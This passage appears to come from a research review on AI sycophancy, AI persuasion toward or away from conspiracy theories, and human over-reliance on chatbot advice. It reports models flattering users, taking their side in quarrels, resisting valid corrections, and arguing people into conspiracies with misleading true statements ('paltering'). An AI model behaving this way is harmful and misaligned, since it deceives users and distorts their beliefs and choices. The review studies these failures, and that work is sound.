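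They tested three fixes on Mem0. The first added a warning that the notes might contain opinions or misconceptions. The second passed the advisor's messages, not just the user's, to the memory system. The third replaced the notes with a prose summary of what both sides had said. The last column shows how well the models recalled facts from other, much longer conversations.

| What the model receives | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Recall |
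|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0's ordinary notes | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Notes with a warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes from both sides' messages | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary did best, but it has no way to reconcile new information with old, so Bensal and colleagues expect it to get worse as a history grows. They had to label the advisor's messages as the user's to get Mem0 to accept them. The notes then often recorded both the misconception and its correction as conflicting views held by the user. A memory system that kept track of who said what would be better in the long term.

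### Refusing a good objection

The user in SPINE is always wrong, so an advisor that never changed its answer would do very well there. In real life, the same advisor would also keep its answer when a user correctly pointed out a mistake, which would make it useless to that user.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both sides of this. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and Lee then challenged every answer, right or wrong, by expressing doubt and asking whether the model was sure. Qwen3-4B started with 66% right. After the challenge, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 questions, it lost about 9 right answers and gained about 15. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the rate at which the model abandons right answers, and *c* the rate at which it corrects wrong ones, then accuracy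 changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

A challenge therefore helps if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 76% here. An advisor with the same two rates that started with 90 of 100 answers right would lose about 12 right answers and gain 4. As advisors become more accurate, each "are you sure?" that comes without evidence puts more right answers at risk, unless advisors also get better at telling which answers to reconsider.

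The gain also depended on allowing replies long enough for the model to reason. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's replies to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 1,024, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. Tests that allow only short replies can therefore understate how readily a model reconsiders its answers.

Training a model to resist pressure can make it less likely to correct its mistakes. After such training by Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking task, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often when given good evidence. But on questions about obscure people and things, the same training made it abandon right answers 42 points less often and correct wrong ones 10 points more often. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept good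 corrections reduced the tradeoff but didn't eliminate it.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that older models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections. The simulated user gave the right answer but said they weren't sure, so some of these rejections may have been reasonable. Training the models to reason about the claim raised acceptance to between 65% and 80%, and they still resisted sycophancy well.

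Some popular tests count a justified change of answer as a failure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) applied the scoring method of an earlier benchmark, SYCON Bench, to 55 conversations in which the user supplies valid new evidence. The method recorded a change of side in 25, and the researchers' own judge found nothing wrong in 14 of those. The researchers also repeated another test, SycEval, and found that 9 of the 40 replies it flagged as sycophantic were valid corrections of a wrong answer. A developer who trained a model to do well on these tests would be training it to ignore good objections.

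FIGS has separate rules for resisting pressure and for updating on evidence. None of the eight models it tested broke the updating rule, which is encouraging, but the test may be too easy. In the comparison with SYCON, the advisor kept its position and passed in 21 conversations. Its first answer was already right in most of these, so the evidence didn't require a change and a stubborn advisor would have passed too.

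### How the newest models score

FIGS also has the most recent scores, for models released up to September 2026. A simulated user talks to each model for five turns and presses for a preferred answer, such as that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A judge model checks whether the advisor's claims, praise and recommendations go beyond the evidence. It separately checks whether the advisor acknowledges what the user has shared about their feelings and situation. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Astra gave a sycophantic reply in 27.4% of 390 conversations, about the same as Grok 4.6 (26.2%). The rate was 42.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 55.1% for GLM 5.3 and 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of the eight models gave a sycophantic reply in roughly half of the conversations or more.

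These scenarios are also harder than average, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each and preferred the one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. About two thirds of the failures were mild, and the advisor could have avoided them by removing or correcting one clause. 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test of first replies alone would have missed nearly all of them.

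The researchers then added a system prompt (instructions given to the model before the conversation) telling it to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in every model, to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the models also failed more often to respond properly to the user's feelings or situation. In the 110 conversations designed to test this, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra, from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini.

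Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. It cut sycophancy by about half or more on the four models they tested it with, without making them colder than they were with no instructions. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell to 8.2% and Gemini's to 24.9%. So a model can be warm without being sycophantic, but the researchers tuned this prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, and it may not work as well elsewhere.

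## Do people come away with truer beliefs?

AI models played the users in SPINE and FIGS, so those tests measured what an advisor writes under pressure, not what a real person would end up believing. Experiments with people have had conflicting results. In some, a few minutes with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, which is known to be hard to correct. In others, a few minutes drew people towards such theories or made them surer that they were right in a quarrel.

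### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. An AI condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Randomly chosen participants then had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue them out of the theory. The model had seen what they wrote, so it could address the specific evidence each person relied on. The other participants chatted with it about a neutral topic. The conversations took about eight minutes.

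Arguing with the model lowered belief by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second, compared with the neutral chat. When the researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, their belief had not gone back up. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. But most participants still leaned towards their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had argued with the model ended up below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

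The effect might have arisen because people trusted a machine to be neutral, because a patient conversation made them less defensive, or because the model had good evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations in two further experiments with 2,193 people, removing one possible cause at a time. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. For others, they presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or instructed the model to inform without trying to persuade. The effect survived all of these changes, and shrank substantially only when the model had to persuade people without using evidence or arguments. Smaller reductions could have gone unnoticed, because the researchers chose group sizes that would reliably reveal a halving of the effect.

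The effect also held when participants received a single message instead of a dialogue, as long as the model had tailored it to what they had written. The back-and-forth seems to have mattered less than giving the model each person's reasons before it replied.

A model arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of rebuttals, but in the days after a shocking event it may have hardly any facts to use. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, one with 472 people within 11 days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants suspected some kind of plot. They either argued with a model, read a list of the known facts, or chatted with a model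 about something irrelevant.

Compared with the irrelevant chat, the argument lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list alone lowered belief by only about one point. This fits the finding that people respond to facts that bear on their own reasons. The effect was roughly half as large as in 2024, as one would expect if facts account for most of the effect and few are available.

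In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more on urging caution, because so much was still unknown. Participants became less confident that there was a plot without becoming more trusting of the official explanation, which barely existed yet. That seems like the right response to very little evidence.

The later effects were mixed. When a second gunman threatened Trump two months after the first, people who had argued with the model had about half the odds of thinking the truth about the new attempt would stay hidden. About a month after the Kirk experiment, 872 participants from all three groups answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Those who had argued with the model were no less suspicious about the shooting than the others, but they scored about 3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general. Whether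 such conversations also make people better at judging the next false claim for themselves is a separate question.

### Talking people into one

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model to reduce belief, and it would presumably have tried just as hard if a plot had been real. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model is told to increase belief instead. Each of the 2,724 Americans in the final sample chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half, for up to ten messages each.

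The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. The first used a model whose safeguards they had removed, and the second used the standard model. In the third, they told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A separate AI with web access checked the factual claims and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | Accuracy of claims for | Accuracy of claims against |
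|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 points | −11.2 points | 90 | 91 |

In the first two versions, people who heard the case against their conspiracy theory changed their beliefs no more, on average, than people who heard the case for it. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The largest changes were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first version, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it.

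The instruction to be accurate gave truth a clear advantage. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, while arguments in favour lost more than half their effect. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it failed. It often started out in favour, began listing accurate facts, and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, the effect was about two thirds smaller than with the standard model.

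The remaining effect relied mostly on what the researchers call *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements that are selectively chosen or lack context. The factual advisor in the vaccine simulation misled its user in much the same way. Paltering is hard to catch because someone who checks each claim separately will find little wrong.

Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims. In the first version, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately, and it began by telling people they had been misled, which users would not normally be told. Because of the correction, the experiment can't show whether the new false beliefs would have lasted for two months, as the gains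 did in 2024.

GPT-4o promoted these theories because the researchers asked it to, so the results mainly concern what a careless or hostile operator could do. But accuracy can also suffer when developers only want to make a model persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate. One plausible reason is that factual claims persuade people, so a model made to be more persuasive produces more of them, including some that are false. This trade-off doesn't always occur. In the conspiracy experiments, telling the model to be accurate barely reduced the persuasiveness of its arguments against the theories, presumably because accurate arguments were already the best ones available.

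Many political questions have no agreed truth to measure beliefs against, so researchers measure how extreme the beliefs are instead. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, had chatbots oppose the most polarised political views of 1,035 people in two experiments, and those views became less extreme. Someone who holds a strong view for good reasons becomes less accurate by moving to the middle, so a less extreme view isn't always a truer one. It also matters which way an advisor pulls people when nobody has told it to persuade. According to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), the Financial Times' data editor argues that AI tends to draw users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgment. That pull would have helped Joe Riley, who moved away from both.

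### Surer of being right in a quarrel

An advisor can also distort users' beliefs without trying to persuade them, by taking their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models do this. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster, yet the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models are from GPT-4o's generation, so current ones may behave differently.

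Cheng and her colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives, and the chatbot either approved or disapproved of their behaviour.

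After the live chat, people whose chatbot approved rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. These judgments did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, or on whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI.

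People who read the approving reply in the imagined disputes ended up with less accurate beliefs, at least by the standards of the forum that had judged those disputes. Nobody had judged who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been justified in feeling more certain.

A bigger difficulty is that every participant received either approval or disapproval. Suppose people who consulted nobody would have rated themselves 4.5 out of 7. A one-point gap between the groups could mean that approval raised ratings to 5.5 and disapproval had no effect. It could also mean that disapproval lowered them to 3.5 and approval had no effect, in which case the sycophantic chatbot did no harm compared with not asking. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore show that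 a sycophantic advisor is worse than a critical one for people who are in the wrong, but not that it is worse than having no advisor.

### Thirty decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compares decisions people made alone with decisions they made after talking to a chatbot. In March 2026, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest in stocks, how much to share with a stranger and how much tax somebody owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help and others after chatting for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

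The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, but it still pulled people away from that leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart in their choices (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices vary). After talking to the ordinary chatbot, they were 0.81 apart, about a fifth less. The more sycophantic chatbot, with 77% supporting considerations, left a gap of 1.00, too close to the no-chat figure to count as a difference. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% thought the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap.

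A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean truer beliefs, because some tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, have no right answer. On the seven tasks that did have one, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by a modest 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more confident in their decisions, including on the tasks without a right answer, where nobody can say whether the extra confidence was justified.

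Surprisingly, advice slanted towards people's own views moved them away from those views. Conlon and Schwardmann think people picked up useful information and allowed for the slant, as the rational users in their theoretical model do. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly coherent. The gap shrank more in conversations where the chatbot stated more objective facts and, on tasks with a right answer, where it mentioned a number close to the correct one. It also shrank more among people who use AI at least weekly, who may know what to expect from a chatbot. Extra time to think is a less likely explanation, because neither the length of the chat nor the number of questions the chatbot asked made a detectable difference. These are correlations, however, and frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

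### Can both be right?

The two sets of results conflict less when we make the same comparison in both. Both experiments found that people stayed closer to their own view with a more sycophantic chatbot than with a less sycophantic one. Only Conlon and Schwardmann could also test whether people would have done better without a chatbot, and in their tasks people mostly would not have.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed gun control and other political issues with chatbots. Some chatbots were told to agree, some were told to disagree, and some had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, the chatbot with no special instructions did not change people's political attitudes, but those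 told to agree or disagree sometimes did.

How much relevant information the advisor has also matters. A chatbot given a tax problem has all the details and the rules for tax brackets, so it can correct a mistake even while flattering the person who made it. When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side, and the user may most need to know how things looked to the other person. In Cheng's experiments, approving replies mentioned that person less often than critical replies did. An advisor with few relevant facts can add little except approval or disapproval. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle also fits this explanation, because the chatbot mostly offered examples that matched the user's guess.

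But if personal subjects were the whole explanation, the moral and social tasks among the 30 decisions should have come out worse than the rest, and the difference was not significant. Perhaps those tasks mattered too little to the participants, since deciding how much of three dollars to send to a stranger isn't much like deciding whether to apologise to your sister. The participants had also formed their leanings only a minute or two earlier, so they had little to defend. Yet the conspiracy believers were far more committed to their views, and many of them still shifted when they heard good evidence.

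None of these experiments closely resembles the long conversations that people worry about most. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had six or seven chats each, but every chat was about a new decision. The 2024 study followed up after two months, but its participants had talked for only eight minutes. In the vaccine simulation, the damage came from repeated sycophancy, and Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours. With practice, people might learn to discount flattery, as the results for frequent users tentatively suggest, or small distortions might accumulate. We can't learn which from a single short conversation. Averages can also hide a small group of people who are badly misled.

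### What people like

People often prefer the advisor that agrees with them. In Cheng's experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones. In the live chats, they trusted the approving chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. Participants often described a chatbot that merely echoed their views as objective, fair or honest. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

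Something similar happened with the conspiracy theories, although these participants had started out unsure. In the first version of the experiment, they rated the strength of the AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted their theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They also found the promoting AI more collaborative and thought it gave them more new information, but they judged the two about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among those who had heard the case for the theory. So a user's good opinion of a conversation is poor evidence that it has made her beliefs more accurate.

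In the 30-decision study, by contrast, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference could be due to chance. But the ordinary chatbot was already flattering, whereas the comparison chatbot in Cheng's experiments told people that they had behaved badly. People may well want some agreement, but not more than an ordinary chatbot already gives them.

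If people don't want more flattery than they already get, developers have less reason to supply it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Astra. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance has shown no upward trend since 2024. Their participants also chose sensibly when to ask for help. They were more eager to consult the chatbot about complex problems and those with a right answer, and less eager to consult it about moral ones. Outside the laboratory, people seem less selective. According to a survey cited by Cheng and her colleagues, nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice.

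## When does reliance on the advisor become over-reliance?

Somebody who asks an AI about a relationship may be right to follow the answer, argue with it or ignore it. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong, so we can't tell whether people rely on an advisor too much from how often they follow it.

### Two rates and a hundred questions

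Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two rates to measure how appropriately people rely on advice. A person first answers a question alone, then sees the advice and answers again. The first rate is how often people adopt the advice when their own answer was wrong and the advice is right. The second is how often they reject the advice when their own answer was right and the advice is wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both.

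Suppose a user and an AI advisor each answer the same 100 questions. She gets 70 right, the advisor gets 85 right, and they are both right on 60.

| | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 60 | 10 |
| User wrong | 25 | 5 |

Her reliance matters only for the 35 questions on which exactly one of them is right. If she adopts right advice at a rate *a* and resists wrong advice at a rate *s*, her final score is

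$$60+25a+10s.$$

She scores 70 if she ignores the advisor and 85 if she always follows it. If she could always tell which of them was right, she would score 95.

Now suppose she becomes more independent and follows the advisor in only 80% of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. She adopts right advice 80% of the time and resists wrong advice 20% of the time, which gives her 60 + 20 + 2, or 82. That is three fewer than blind following would give her, because she gains two right answers and loses five. To beat blind following while adopting only 80% of the right advice, she would have to resist wrong advice more than half the time. When the two rates add up to 100%, as they do here, she has no discrimination, meaning she is no more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice.

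*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

If a user can't tell which of her 35 answers to keep, she can't do better than the 85 she gets by always following the advisor, even though never resisting wrong advice looks like the most extreme form of over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore uses a different benchmark, the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's. If she feels sure of her answer on 8 of the 10 questions where only she is right, and on none of the 25 where only the advisor is, she could score 93 by keeping her answer whenever she feels sure. If she follows the advisor anyway, she loses those 8 answers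 to over-reliance. She also loses the other 2, but not to over-reliance, because she had no way of telling that she was right.

Agreement and accuracy are simpler measures, but both can mislead. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreeing with an AI is not the same as relying on it, and this user would agree with the advisor on at least 60 questions without seeing its answers. If she goes from following the advisor in 80% of disagreements to following it in 90%, her accuracy score rises from 82 to 83.5, even though she is no better at spotting its mistakes.

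Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants could see what each source suggested separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants who saw them agree still followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing them disagree made no difference. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more, and their decisions improved, as one would expect when the AI is usually right. Agreement between two sources is often evidence in ordinary life, so the participants may have been applying a sensible rule in a study designed to make it useless. But a user who sees an advisor present several matching considerations is in much the same position, since she usually can't tell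 whether they are independent.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which means giving a tool a defined subtask while keeping control of the reasoning. A man choosing a mortgage is offloading if he has the advisor work out the monthly payments. He is surrendering if he asks the advisor which mortgage to take and signs for it without thinking it over.

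Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. Many people say that the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Most participants could consult ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random, with a short explanation. The first experiment, with 359 people, had these results:

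| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

Many of the people counted in the second figure would have fallen for the tempting wrong answer anyway, so the figure, though alarming, doesn't mean that people gave up 80% of their right answers. Shaw and Nave didn't record first answers, but we can roughly estimate the chatbot's effect. Its wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points overall, although people consulted it on only 53% of those puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when nobody consulted it, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations, and right advice led to about 46 more. Right and wrong advice were about equally common,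 yet people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it.

People's confidence rose more than their accuracy when they used the chatbot. People without it were 65% confident on average, about 20 points too high. People with it were 77% confident, about 26 points too high, and those who received more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident.

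These results can't show how hard participants were thinking. A participant might have carefully considered the explanation for a wrong but plausible answer and found it convincing. But the third experiment suggests that many could have thought harder. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback, and also followed slightly more of its right ones (92% compared with 88%). So they were more sceptical overall and also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It isn't clear how much of this came from the money and how much from the feedback. Someone deciding whether to change careers has a lot at stake, but may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

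### Losing "I don't know"

In Schemmer's two rates, a person is always either right or wrong, but sometimes the best response is to give no answer yet. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI, which the researchers expected to get nearly all the questions wrong.

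In the first of five experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment and supplied wrong answers prepared in advance, those rates were 44% and 3%.

In the next experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. They declined 2% of the questions with the AI available and 21% without it. With the AI, their average confidence rose from 38 to 74 out of 100, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 17%. Reminding them of the money before every question raised the share they declined to 8% with the AI and 41% without it. In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it, as now often happens with search engines, and the gap between having the AI and not having it was about as large.

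Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results because the advice was usually wrong. That seems too strong, because the participants didn't know it was wrong. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%, and somebody used to good answers from chatbots might reasonably expect that. The newer models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. The participants missed that a model trained mostly on text may lack information about a minor visual detail in a film. They had no practice at recognising such gaps, and the AI's answers gave them little help.

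This matters in a long conversation because later steps build on earlier ones. The woman weighing a job offer could have said at the start that she didn't know enough about the new employer, and talked to someone who works there. If the advisor gives her a plausible guess instead, she may spend the next three weeks reasoning from it.

### Who checks, and how

A user who can't tell whether an answer is right by reading it can still look it up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Everyone saw a chatbot's answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

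Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of the question and others trusted the chatbot by default. Checking everything catches more errors, but nobody can do that over hundreds of turns. People who check according to temperament also won't save their effort for the answers that need it.

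Half the participants used a chatbot with a warm style, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others did. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training a model to sound warmer can make it validate more false beliefs. Warmth may therefore both increase a chatbot's errors and make users less likely to reject them.

Participants who consulted a second AI tended to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. This is weaker support for asking another chatbot than it looks, because people chose their own sources and those who turned to a second AI may have differed in other ways. The researchers had also planted the wrong answers, so there was no particular reason for a second AI to repeat them. Real AI advisors are trained on much of the same text and are more likely to share a mistake. Participants also had little reason to check at all, since they earned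 ten pence for every answer, right or wrong.

Asking the *same* advisor again is even riskier. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people from two universities as they used a chatbot with planted errors to answer quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who accepted more errors tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole sections of the chatbot's replies. Some of them hesitated over an error and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. A follow-up probably feels like checking to the person asking it. Allan Brooks also asked ChatGPT for reality checks and accepted its answers.

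It is easier to make people distrust an advisor than to help them judge when to trust it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a test of three interventions. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some of its versions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

### The right advice for the wrong reasons

Many questions that people bring to an advisor have no answer key, and then the reasons behind the advice may matter as much as the advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisors replied to each. For a father who puts family first, the replies would go roughly like this:

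- Keep the family time, because being there is how you care for your children.
- Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for your children in the long run.

When participants chose which advisor to ask, they picked the third kind 40% of the time and each of the others roughly 30%. The third kind shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. This is a little surprising, because in the experiments on quarrels people preferred the chatbot that took their side. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have wanted the "opposite" one.

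The second reply shows why agreement on a decision is a poor test of advice. The father gets the answer he wanted and has no obvious reason to question it. If he also accepts the reasoning, he will have accepted a reason to take the bigger offer when it comes.

Participants also considered giving the advisors new tasks. The share who wanted none of the three advisors was 12% for consulting one and 38% for letting one act on their behalf. People evidently distinguish between asking for advice and handing over a decision, at least when a researcher asks them directly about a hypothetical choice. In a chat that has been running for weeks, they may move from asking for advice to handing over decisions without ever choosing to.

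### What people hand over in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in their sample of Claude conversations and distinguished three ways a conversation can distort what a person thinks or does. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The advisor might persuade her that the forest is worthless scrubland, which distorts her picture of reality. It might press her to put economic needs before wildlife when that isn't what she values, which distorts her value judgment. Or she might be short of time and have it write her public comment, which then doesn't say what she thinks. This distorts her action, even though she understood the facts and knew what she valued.

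Conversations rarely had the potential for severe distortion, and when they did, it most often concerned the user's picture of reality. This potential was considerably more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In one pattern, people had the advisor write their romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before replying, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. They seemed to send the messages nearly word for word and came back for the next. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

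Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an advisor is harmful only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. They could mostly measure only the potential for such harm, because they rarely saw what happened after the chat. Users rated the riskier conversations highly, perhaps because people misjudge what is good for them, or because some of them want to hand decisions over. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who was sending feedback could explain that.

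We also can't learn much about any one person from a rate per conversation. The researchers analysed each transcript separately to protect privacy, so they couldn't see whether someone who once asked for options was asking to be told what to do months later.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) could follow individuals because 52 Americans ran their entire ChatGPT or Claude histories through an automatic classifier and shared the results. The histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The classifier picked out personal questions without a factual answer and sorted them by what the person wanted. A user who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" is treating the advisor as an oracle, an authority that decides, while one who asks "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" keeps the decision for themselves.

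Within the same person, the odds that a personal question took the oracle form rose by about 40% a year. Someone who started at 50% would be at 58% a year later. The share of *all* messages that took this form stayed flat, partly because people asked less often for personal messages written from scratch.

Participants often underestimated how much they used AI as an oracle. Before seeing their results, they ranked the ways they used AI. When an oracle use was among someone's three most frequent, they had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. After seeing the results, one participant asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Of the 52 participants, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said the amount was about right.

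The wording of a question is weak evidence that someone has surrendered their judgment, though. In two public collections of chats, over 90% of questions about understanding people or judging behaviour counted as oracle use, but this may just reflect how people talk. Most of us would ask a friend "Does this text mean that she is upset?" rather than "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" A person can also ask for a verdict and then reject it. The rise in oracle use over time is stronger evidence, but AI advisors improved enormously over the same years, so some of the extra deference may have been deserved.

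People seem to ask an AI for verdicts more readily than they ask each other. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a partner labelled as either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote the replies in both cases. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages to the "AI" and 11% of messages to the "person". The researchers told the model to write like a human when it was labelled as a person, so the replies as well as the label may have contributed to the difference.

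### Can reliance feed on itself?

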